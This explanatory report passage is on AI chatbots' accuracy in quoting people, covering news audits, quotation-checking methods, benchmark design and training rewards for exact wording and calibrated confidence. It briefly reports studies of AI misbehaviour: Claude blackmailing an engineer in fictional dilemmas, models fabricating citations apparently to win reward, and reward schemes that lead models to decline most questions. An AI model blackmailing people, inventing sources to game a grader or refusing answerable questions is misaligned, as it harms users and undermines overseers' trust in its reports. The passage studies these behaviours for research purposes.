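Another method is to prevent the model from miscopying. Suppose the model has Frank Graham's column, opens a quotation and gets as far as "in seventh". The next word in the column is "place", so the software sets the probability of every token to zero except "place" and the token that closes the quotation.

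*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early DeepMind system that sent the user's question to Google, read the results, and wrote a short answer with a supporting quotation and the title of its source. GopherCite was constrained to copy quotations exactly. Without that constraint, it did so only about 75% of the time. Human raters found the answer plausible and supported by its quotation for 80% of short factual questions and 67% of questions that needed an explanation.

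GopherCite could also reply "I don't know". A second model scored each answer together with its quotation, and the system declined to answer if the score fell below a threshold. When it declined about 30% of the questions, the success rates on the rest rose to about 90% and 80%. Abstaining this way doesn't require the model to judge its own memory, because the score depends on evidence that a reader can also see.

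In *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026) tested a similar constraint on three small open models. When the models wrote quotations freely, between 37% and 96% of the quoted passages were in the source, depending on the model and the subject. With the constraint, the figure was 98–100%. The few failures seem to have occurred when a model produced the opening bracket and the next letter as a single token, so the software didn't detect that a quotation had begun. A check of the finished answer would catch these. The constraint also slowed the models down, from about two seconds to about six on long medical documents.

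Developers can use existing tools to connect a model's answer to its sources. Anthropic added a citations feature to its API in January 2025. According to its documentation, the software splits a document into sentences, the model points to the ones it relies on, and the software extracts their text and attaches it to the answer. The excerpt is an exact copy, but the model writes the answer's own sentences, so any quotation marks in them need a separate check. The feature also couldn't cite scanned pages without machine-readable text, according to the documentation, and many old newspapers survive in that form. OpenAI and Google offer search tools that link parts of an answer to web pages. These links help readers find a page but don't guarantee that the quoted words are on it.

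Current models often copy accurately when told to, even without any constraint. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 models sections of medical guidelines, asked them 222 questions, and told them to back each claim with a verbatim quotation. Eleven models attached an accurate quotation to at least 90% of their claims. All 682 quotations from Gemini 3.8 Flash were exact.

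Telling a model to copy exactly seems to matter a great deal. In that test, 97.4% of GPT-5.4's quotations passed the check, about twice its rate in *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, where the models weren't given this instruction. The language and material also differed, so the instruction may explain only part of the gap. A developer should still give the instruction, and then run the check.

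### How well chatbots quote the news

Ordinary users can't set these instructions, so audits of finished products are a better guide to what they see. In December 2024 the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news and told them to use BBC articles as sources. BBC journalists found significant problems in 51% of the answers, Nieman Lab reported. Of the quotations the assistants attributed to BBC articles, 13% had altered wording or did not appear in the cited article.

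The EBU study repeated the exercise with 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025 they asked the free versions of the same four assistants 30 common questions, and journalists rated 2,709 answers. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their sites lifted the blocks for the test, but 45% of the answers still had a significant problem, most often with sourcing.

Only 1,053 of the answers contained a direct quotation. The journalists checked whether the words matched the cited source and whether the assistant had named the right speaker. The percentages below come from the study's raw counts.

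| Assistant | Answers with quotations | Significant problem | Some problem | No problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 262 | 11% | 25% | 60% |
| Copilot | 190 | 4% | 23% | 71% |
| Gemini | 290 | 20% | 36% | 34% |
| Perplexity | 311 | 11% | 26% | 62% |
| All four | 1,053 | 12% | 28% | 55% |

In the remaining cases, the journalists answered "don't know". About 40% of answers with quotations had at least a minor fault. In at least 87 of the 128 significant cases, the assistant misquoted even though it had cited the broadcaster whose journalist was checking the answer.

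The BBC's 13% is a share of quotations, while the EBU's 12% is a share of answers, so an answer with three bad quotations counted only once in the EBU's figure. Comparing the two percentages therefore can't show whether the assistants had got better at quoting.

For CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 articles by 20 publishers and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts that a Google search would trace to the original within the first three results. The tools still gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but signalled doubt only 15 times. The test measured whether the tools identified the right source. It couldn't show whether they alter wording, because the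 researchers supplied the words.

All of these models are now old, and newer audits suggest that chatbots have become much better at finding news. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC reporting for *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. The best four scored over 90%, though accuracy fell when the chatbots had no options to choose from. More than 70% of the errors occurred because the chatbot had found the wrong page or no useful page.

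Some of the questions asked for exact quotations, but Suzgun and colleagues give no separate score for them. Forum AI put a larger set of questions to four chatbots, and there seems to be no separate score for quotations there either. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections had a factual error, which could be anything from a wrong date to an invented speech. The EBU (2025) was looking for ways to repeat its study regularly, but no 2026 round appears to have been published. The best figures for misquotation by deployed chatbots are therefore about 18 months old. Today's rates are probably lower, but nobody seems to have measured them.

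### What an exact copy can't fix

Finding the words of a quotation in a source doesn't show that the named person said them. ChatGPT told Radio-Canada's journalists that Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, had called American tariffs a "stupid trade war". He had actually said, "It's a very stupid thing to do." The EBU study suggests that the mistake came from news outlets that wrote of a "stupid" trade war, with only the first word in quotation marks. The full phrase may therefore have been on the page, even though "trade war" was the reporter's wording. A program that checks quotations should confirm that the whole passage is inside quotation marks in the source.

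The speaker needs a check too. ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with a minister's description of Ukraine's minerals deal as "balanced and fair", although the page it cited named the minister. (Models also sometimes left out the right author in the AttriBench test when the prompt supplied the name.)

Sometimes the page contains a misquotation. All four news outlets misquoted Mitt Romney's line about welfare, so a model that copied any of their versions exactly would also have misquoted him, and a working link would have given readers even less reason to doubt the quotation.

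Search can also reinforce a user's mistake. If someone asks about "Nice guys finish last" and the model searches for those words with Durocher's name, it will mostly find pages that repeat the misquotation, and the number of results will look like confirmation. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots that scored 88–96% on accurate questions fell to 19–70% when the question contained a subtle false detail. A question about a half-remembered quotation often contains such a detail. It's safer to search for the occasion, or for one distinctive phrase without the supposed speaker's name.

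A republished copy can also differ from the original. In the Tow Center's test, Perplexity Pro cited republished versions of three of the ten *Texas Tribune* articles. Most copies are probably identical, so the main harm is that the newspaper loses credit. But in the *Ottawa Journal*'s version of Graham's column, "seventh place" became "last place", and a model that found only that version would have no sign of the change.

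A quotation that matches the speaker's own book word for word can still mislead if it stops too soon. In *On the Origin of Species*, Charles Darwin wrote that it seems "absurd in the highest possible degree" to suppose that natural selection formed the eye, then explained how it could have done so. People who reject evolution have often quoted only the first part. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) scores citations for such distortions, including claims that have lost an important qualifier or reversed the source's meaning. To catch them, someone has to read the sentences around the quotation.

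The quotation may also be accurate but too short to support the claim beside it. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5 attached exact quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. For example, it claimed that a patient should start low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks of pregnancy, but the quotation covered only the dose and the reason for taking it, not when to start. When another model searched the same guideline sections for the missing evidence, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%, so Opus 5 had mostly quoted too little rather than made things up. A reader who sees a senator's exact words next to a claim about what she promised could easily miss a gap like this.

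Other remarks can't be looked up because there's no text to search. A speech may survive only as a recording, and an automatic transcript can contain errors. Many books exist only on paper or behind a paywall. A paywall doesn't always stop a chatbot from answering. An audit of Canadian news by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) found that models covered 64% of paywalled stories and 70% of free ones, mostly by finding free versions elsewhere. Those versions may be good enough for the facts of a story, but a model that uses them to check a quotation is often relying on somebody else's copy or summary of the article.

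### Where to look first

When sources disagree, a model should give more weight to those nearer the top of this list:

1. **The original text or a recording.** This settles the wording, unless there are several editions or the recording is unclear.
2. **A scholarly edition or the work of a quotation researcher.** An editor or researcher has usually compared the surviving versions and explained the differences.
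3. **Reports from the time.** Several independent reports are better than one, since newspapers often copied each other.
4. **Quotation websites.** Sites that cite a source are useful for finding that source. Those that give only a name and a sentence are close to worthless as evidence.

The model should rank a modern researcher above a newspaper from the week of the speech because a search might turn up only one of the reports, and that one could be inaccurate. But researchers make mistakes, so the model should open the reports they cite if it can.

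For Durocher, the first step fails because no recording is known. At the second step, Ralph Keyes's research and Barry Popik's clippings both lead to Graham's column in the *New York Journal-American*. The column is also the earliest known report, so the model can quote its "seventh place" sentence as Graham's account. A model that started with quotation websites would probably have stopped at "Nice guys finish last".

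### When the search finds nothing

An empty search is strong evidence against a quotation only if the search would probably have found a real one. Let *p* be the probability that the quotation is genuine before the search, and *s* the chance that the search would find it if it were. Assuming that the search never turns up a source for a false quotation, the probability that the quotation is genuine after an empty search is

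*p*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *ps*)

The table starts from even odds, with made-up values of *s*:

| Supposed source | Chance of finding a genuine quotation | Probability it is genuine after an empty search |
|---|---|---|
| A private conversation | 5% | 49% |
| A speech covered by a local paper | 40% | 38% |
| A book with searchable full text | 98% | 2% |

Most private conversations go unrecorded, so finding no record of one hardly changes the odds that it happened. But if a sentence attributed to a book isn't in the book, that attribution is almost certainly wrong, though the person may have said it somewhere else. For example, a quotation attributed to Meredith Broussard's *Artificial Unintelligence* was missing from the book because it came from a radio interview.

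The value of *s* depends on the search as well as the source. The Tow Center's excerpts were all real and easy to find with Google, yet the AI tools usually failed to identify them, so one quick web search by a chatbot is much weaker evidence than a search of a book's full text. The user may also have the wording slightly wrong or be quoting a different translation, so a search for the exact sentence can miss a genuine line. The model should search for a few distinctive words and the general idea before it gives up.

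The model should then tell the user what it searched, without claiming that the person never said the line. For the book, it could write, "I searched the full text of *Artificial Unintelligence* and this sentence isn't there. She may have said it elsewhere, but I haven't found a source." For a private remark, it could write, "I found no record of this conversation. It may have happened, but I wouldn't print the words as his without a source." If the search turned up a similar line with a good source, the model should offer that line and point out the difference.

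A search that finds nothing should also lower the model's confidence in its memory. Suppose it was 92% confident that a line came from a book, just enough to quote it in an ordinary answer under the earlier rule. If a search that had a 98% chance of finding the line, were it in the book, finds nothing, the formula reduces that confidence to about 19%, and the model should no longer quote the line.

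By the same formula, 92% confidence in a private remark would barely change, but the result would be too high. A model can only have learned of a private remark from text. If it produces one that a search doesn't find, the page has disappeared, the search missed it, or the model made the remark up. The model can't distinguish these cases, so it should at most describe the remark as an unconfirmed lead, without quotation marks.

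## How the behaviour could be trained and tested

Developers will learn little about whether a model follows their policy on quotations by reading a few of its answers, because invented quotations look like genuine ones. They can instead extend the test of recall and confidence proposed earlier to cover paraphrases, corrections and hedging, with the model still answering from memory.

### Five kinds of question

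| Kind of item | Example question | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, with a secure text | What did Churchill tell the Commons in May 1940 that he had to offer? | The official wording, in quotation marks, without a hedge |
| Genuine, but best known in a wrong form | What did Leo Durocher say about nice guys in 1946? | Frank Graham's wording, credited to his column, or a faithful paraphrase |
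| Credited to the wrong person | When did Marilyn Monroe say "Well-behaved women seldom make history"? | Laurel Thatcher Ulrich wrote it, in 1976 |
| Fabricated | Where in *How Emotions Are Made* does Lisa Feldman Barrett say "Emotions aren't just reactions to truth"? | The model knows of no such line in the book |
| Fragment supplied by a user | Which general said plans never survive the first battle? Eisenhower? | Probably Moltke, with a warning about the wording |

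Fabricated items are the hardest to write, because the tester has to be sure that the line isn't real. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, had the same problem with academic references and court cases. A third of the study's 900 questions asked for works that don't exist. Naboulsi discarded any title that closely matched an entry in four databases, then any that was too similar in meaning to a real one. In a trial, the second check caught all 30 near-duplicates. It also rejected three of six works that were only related to a real one, but losing a few usable questions does no harm.

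No database contains everything a person has said, so a search can't prove that someone never made a remark. Testers are safer attributing a false quotation to a source that can be searched in full, such as a book or a speech with a complete transcript. They should keep these quotations private, because otherwise people could start repeating them as real.

The test should present each fragment with no name, with the right name, with a wrong name, and with a wrong name plus an impressive source, because a source named by the user may mislead the model. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) tested seven models on its benchmark, *AuthorityBench*, and all of them hallucinated more when the prompt contained a citation, whether real or invented. A phrase like "As Eisenhower wrote in his memoirs" could have the same effect.

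### Fame, language, date and stakes

A test made up of lines from Churchill and Einstein would make every model look good, so testers could vary the items by fame, language and historical period. Three levels of fame, four languages, three periods and five kinds of item would make 180 combinations, or 1,800 items at ten for each. Testers could then put every item into a casual question, a newspaper article and a court filing, giving 5,400 prompts that would show whether a model takes more care when a mistake would do more harm.

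Quotations should be in their original language, with any published translation listed separately. Otherwise a model could translate a line itself and get credit for an exact quotation.

Remarks made after a model's training cutoff need to be tested as a separate group, since the model can't have memorised them. Naboulsi had to replace 45 court opinions from 2023 or later that were mistakenly included in a group of works supposed to be in the models' training data.

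The test also needs people too obscure for any model to have memorised their words. Naboulsi's obscure works had between 2 and 49 citations, so a model might have been trained on some of them. Testers could record short interviews with volunteers and keep the recordings offline. If a model is asked what one of these people said, the correct answer is "I don't know". Any quotation it produces is almost certainly invented, so these items are easy to grade.

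### What to score

The answer key for each item should list the accepted wordings, the speaker, the source and any well-known false versions. The model would answer in ordinary prose, then rate its confidence that it has the speaker and the wording right. Half of the prompts should not ask for these ratings, because users seldom do and asking could make the model more careful than usual.

Six scores would cover the behaviour:

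- Exact match: the share of passages in quotation marks that match an accepted wording. The program may ignore spacing and fillers, but not a changed word or a missing sentence break.
- Paraphrase fidelity: the share of attributed paraphrases that meet the four conditions given earlier. Graders need the source in front of them.
- Correct speaker: how often the model gives the right name, a wrong name and no name.
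- Calibration: the Brier score, explained below, for the speaker and again for the wording.
- False corrections: the share of accurate quotations supplied by users that the model changes or disputes.
- Needless hedging: the share of correct claims that the model hedges even though it gets them right in ten out of ten separate attempts.

The exact-match score should be reported with the share of all secure quotations that the model reproduced exactly. A model could score 100% on exact match by quoting one line of *Hamlet* correctly and nothing else.

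The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated confidence and what turned out to be true:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*q* − *a*)²

Here *N* is the number of answers, *q* is the confidence from 0 to 1, and *a* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. A right answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, while a wrong answer given with the same confidence adds 0.81.

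Tests should score false corrections separately, because a model trained to dispute famous quotations may start disputing real ones. When Li and colleagues shifted a model's internal activity towards truthful answers, four of its answers to TruthfulQA's 16 questions about misquotations changed from false to true, and two changed from true to false. One of those two was about Sarah Palin's real remark that you can see Russia from Alaska.

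### A small example

Suppose three models each answer 20 questions that describe a genuine remark and ask who said it and what the exact words were. Ten of the remarks are famous and ten are obscure. Every model names the right speaker for all the famous remarks and four of the obscure ones, but can reproduce the exact wording of only the famous ones.

The bold model always gives a quotation, never hedges, and gives 95% confidence that it has named the right speaker. The hedging model gives the same quotations but adds "I think" and "something like" to each, and gives every attribution 50% confidence. The selective model quotes the famous remarks and gives their attributions 95% confidence. For the obscure ones, it gives no wording and names a possible speaker to check, with 40% confidence.

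| | Bold | Hedging | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right speaker | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Exact wording, out of quotations given | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| Wrong wording without a hedge | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Needless hedges | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Brier score for the speaker | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Total value to the user | −30 | −6 | 10 |

The last row uses the earlier values for an ordinary answer, where the penalty for a wrong quotation is 4 without a label and 1.5 with one.

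A test that scored only whether each speaker was named correctly would rank the three models equally. The Brier score identifies the selective model but barely separates the other two, which have opposite faults. It can also reward a model whose confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. A model that was right 70% of the time and gave every speaker 70% confidence would score 0.21, better than either of the two with opposite faults.

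Testers should therefore also pair every right answer with every wrong one and measure how often the right answer has the higher confidence, counting ties as half. A model that always reports 70% confidence scores 50%, which is no better than chance, and the selective model scores 86%.

### What existing benchmarks cover

AttriBench, from Berman and colleagues, doesn't score wording or stated confidence, and TruthfulQA has too few questions about misquotations to compare models.

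*QUILL* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark for the related task of filling a gap in a passage with an apt quotation. The benchmark has 600 passages in English, modern Chinese and classical Chinese. Its five scores measure whether the quotation is genuine, matches any author or source named in the passage, and suits the context, whether the result reads smoothly, and how novel the quotation is.

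GPT-4o, now an old model, supplied a genuine quotation 79% of the time, but matched the source only 23% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 did better on sources, at 39%. When Xiao and colleagues had a model choose from their own collection of 32,022 quotations, it scored 100% on both measures. The test design partly guarantees that result, because the check for genuineness starts by searching the same collection.

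QUILL averages its five scores, which would be a poor choice for a test of honesty. Llama 2 7B got 0.56 overall, close to GPT-4o's 0.61, even though more than half of Llama's quotations weren't genuine. The novelty score also goes up when a search engine finds few pages with the line and when a language model gives the wording a low probability, and both can easily be true of an invented quotation.

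The English part of the collection comes from BrainyQuote, A-Z Quotes and Goodreads, the kind of sites that spread misattributions. Annotators approved 99 of 100 sampled English quotations, but they checked them with search engines, which can return the same popular errors.

Naboulsi's method for invented references would be a good starting point for fabricated quotations. But no single existing benchmark seems to test for all of exact recall of wording, separate confidence in the wording and the speaker, faithful paraphrase, false corrections and needless hedging. Somebody would also have to record the volunteers.

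### Rewarding exact words

In 2024 Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, showed that training can make a model quote more of what it has memorised. Their method, Quote-Tuning, has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each question.
2. A program scores each answer by the share of its 25-character strings that appear in Wikipedia.
3. The program pairs a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one of similar length.
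4. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the first and less likely to write answers like the second.

The training raised Llama 2 7B's score on continuing Wikipedia passages from 25.7% to 59.2%, and the chat version's score on questions people typed into Google from 34.9% to 54.5%. It also worked on questions from a Reddit forum, and scores on four tests of general ability fell by less than two percentage points.

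These results measure how well a model recites Wikipedia, and they don't show that it can learn to quote people accurately. The score doesn't depend on quotation marks or names, so Ulrich's sentence would earn full marks even if the model attributed it to Monroe. Misquotations also get partial credit. "I have nothing to offer but blood, sweat and tears" contains 26 overlapping strings of 25 characters, and 11 of them appear in Churchill's real sentence, for a score of 42%.

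To reward accurate quotation, a grader would have to compare everything inside the quotation marks with the source and give no credit if a word or the speaker is wrong.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Another approach is to reward a model for knowing how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence, and used the reward

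*R* = *a* − (*q* − *a*)²

The first term rewards a right answer, and the second subtracts the Brier penalty. Both are necessary. With the second term alone, a model could score perfectly by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Under the full formula, that answer scores zero, while a model that tries to answer correctly and reports its true probability *p* of being right scores *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*², on average.

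The experiment used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one passage. A model trained only to answer correctly had an average gap of 0.37 between its confidence and its accuracy. Training with the new reward cut the gap to 0.03 and lowered accuracy only slightly, from 63.0% to 62.1%. Asking the first model to think about its uncertainty only reduced the gap to 0.34.

On six other sets of questions, the model's confidence was still off by 21 percentage points, compared with 46 for the model trained only to be right. A model with an error that large can't apply a 92% threshold for using quotation marks. Developers would need to train on quotations directly, because good calibration on trivia may not carry over.

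Another flaw in this reward is that it always favours guessing a quotation over staying silent. A quotation with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.04 on average, and silence earns nothing, so the model would learn to attribute doubtful wording to people while accurately reporting 20% confidence. The developer should also reward a faithful paraphrase. If that reward were 0.85, quoting would be the better choice only when the model was at least 92% sure, because 0.92² is about 0.85.

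Other researchers build abstention into the reward. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. On CRAG, a set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B's share of wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% in tests where it had documents to read. In tests where it answered from memory, wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 16.3%, while right answers fell only from 40.1% to 38.7%. When declining was scored the same as a wrong answer, the model almost never declined.

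Wei and colleagues' reward favours guessing whenever the model is more than 50% sure, which is far too low a threshold for quotations. A larger penalty for wrong answers, as in Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, would raise it. *TIAR* (2026) instead lets the user set a risk level *t* from 0 to 1 and gives the model a score of 2*t* − 1 for declining. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, the model should answer only when its confidence is above *t*. A developer could use a moderate *t* for a toast and a very high one for a court filing.

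Too much reward for declining can make a model stop answering. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that this often happens early in training, when the model gets most questions wrong and declining is the easiest way to improve its score. Their method has the model attempt each question several times, then penalises declining if at least one attempt is right and rewards it if none is. They begin with a stage that mostly rewards right answers. The table compares results for Llama 3.1 8B on the Google questions.

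| Training | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only an instruction to decline if unsure | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 1 for right, 0 for declining, −1 for wrong | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

Training with KARL preserved more correct answers than training with the fixed reward, but it also produced more errors. Its rule would be too lenient for quotations. If a model gets a line right 10% of the time, it has a 57% chance of getting it right at least once in eight attempts, and one success is enough for KARL to train it not to decline. A developer should require the wording to be right in nearly every attempt.

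A strong reward for declining to answer may not be necessary. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

### Teaching the reasons

Training with rewards works best when a program can check whether an answer is correct. But deciding whether to correct a misquotation in a user's toast takes judgement, which developers may be able to teach with written principles and example conversations.

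In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways to stop Claude from behaving badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas reduced the rate of bad behaviour from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which Claude advised users about their own dilemmas worked equally well. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

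None of this involved quotations, and blackmail is a very different problem from misquotation. Still, it suggests that training examples should explain the assistant's choice. In one conversation, the assistant could paraphrase Durocher's remark and add that the popular version is the press's wording. In another, it could quote Hamlet without a caveat because there is no real doubt about the line.

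Example conversations may teach a model to invent quotations if they show it fluently quoting lines it can't recite. Kutasov and colleagues found that a model learned new facts better from documents than from chats, and they suspect that chats full of unfamiliar facts can teach a model to make things up when asked. The developer should first check which lines the model can recite, and use only those in examples of confident quoting.

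Different employers will also want different rules. A newspaper might require exact quotations from documents, while a speechwriter might accept a line quoted from memory if it is labelled as such. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes training a model on randomly chosen sets of principles, so that it learns to check and revise its drafts against whatever rules it is given. If this works for quotations, a newspaper could supply its own stylebook without retraining the model, and its editors could read the model's reasons for keeping or removing quotation marks.

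### How training could misfire

Published gains from this kind of training deserve some caution. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rebuilt five methods for making models more factual and compared them on one base model. Apart from two results on long answers, none was significantly better than the base model without the added training. One method's published model declined to answer most questions in a factual test, and its score went up because the score excluded refusals.

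Ordinary training may encourage invented sources. In Naboulsi's study, models that had only learned to predict text fabricated citations at a rate of 4.8%, compared with 56.7% for models with further training. Asking for citations greatly increased fabrication in the second group. A grader that looked only at surface features preferred the further-trained models' answers 86% of the time, largely because they cited more. Naboulsi doesn't claim to have proved that rewards caused the fabrication, since the models may have been following instructions. Developers should still reward only the quotations that pass a check, rather than the total number in an answer.

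Rewarding a model for exact matches could also teach it to copy protected text. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for the share of its sentences that were supported by a set of passages. Copied sentences nearly always pass that check, so the share of its text that was copied rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and its answers shrank from 74 words to 14. Adding a penalty for copying made the model decline 64.5% of the questions and fill many of its answers with empty sentences.

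Pham and colleagues fixed this by giving no credit to sentences that were copied, unsupported or empty. Across four models and five sets of questions, the error rate in sentences the models wrote themselves typically fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones typically rose by 46%.

Training a model to quote means rewarding some copying, but the developer can limit the reward to words inside quotation marks that the user needs, up to a set length. The training texts should be out of copyright. The model might still learn to recite protected books, so the test should include requests for long passages from them and measure how much the model reproduces, including near-copies without quotation marks.

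If training penalises wrong quotations, the model can avoid the penalty by being vague. "Durocher commented on the Giants" is true but nearly useless. Graders can be too lenient with such answers. Asked what Mark Twain said about false reports of his death, the model in Li and colleagues' experiment answered that he "never claimed to have died", and this was one of the four answers that counted as improvements.

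Pham and colleagues' test for empty sentences would catch some vague answers. A checker judges whether each sentence follows from the question alone, and any sentence that does earns no credit. For paraphrases, testers could add a matching task, in which a grader sees the paraphrase and four real remarks by the same person on similar subjects, then picks the remark being paraphrased. If graders can't do much better than the 25% expected from guessing, the paraphrase is too vague.

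A reward for relevance also helps. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a model trained only for factual precision became more precise, but its answers beat the original model's in only 43.5% of comparisons. Adding a reward for relevance raised this to 54.4% and kept most of the gain in precision. Amatya and colleagues couldn't reproduce that gain, though they trained for only a tenth as long.

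The hardest problem to notice is a grader that shares the model's mistakes about quotations. If both have learned that Churchill said "blood, sweat and tears", the grader will reward the misquotation and may penalise the real line. This could easily happen when one model writes the training material for another. Anthropic, for example, has Claude use its constitution to write example conversations and to rank possible responses. Kutasov and colleagues found that a grading model similar to Claude was poor at identifying good behaviour in their dilemmas, and that using it to select examples worked worse than a simpler filter.

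A grading model from another company would help only a little, because it has probably learned the same misquotations from the same web pages. When an exact text exists, a program should compare the quotation with an answer key that people compiled from original sources. For paraphrases, the grading model should have the source in its prompt, with an instruction to ignore what it remembers.

The grader should check quotations against a stored copy of the source, not a live search. Naboulsi's grader searched the web as it worked, and its searches got worse during the study, so it started failing to confirm real works. Before training starts, developers should also test the grader on famous misquotations alongside the correct versions. If it marks "Nice guys finish last" as Durocher's exact words in the dugout, it isn't ready to be used.
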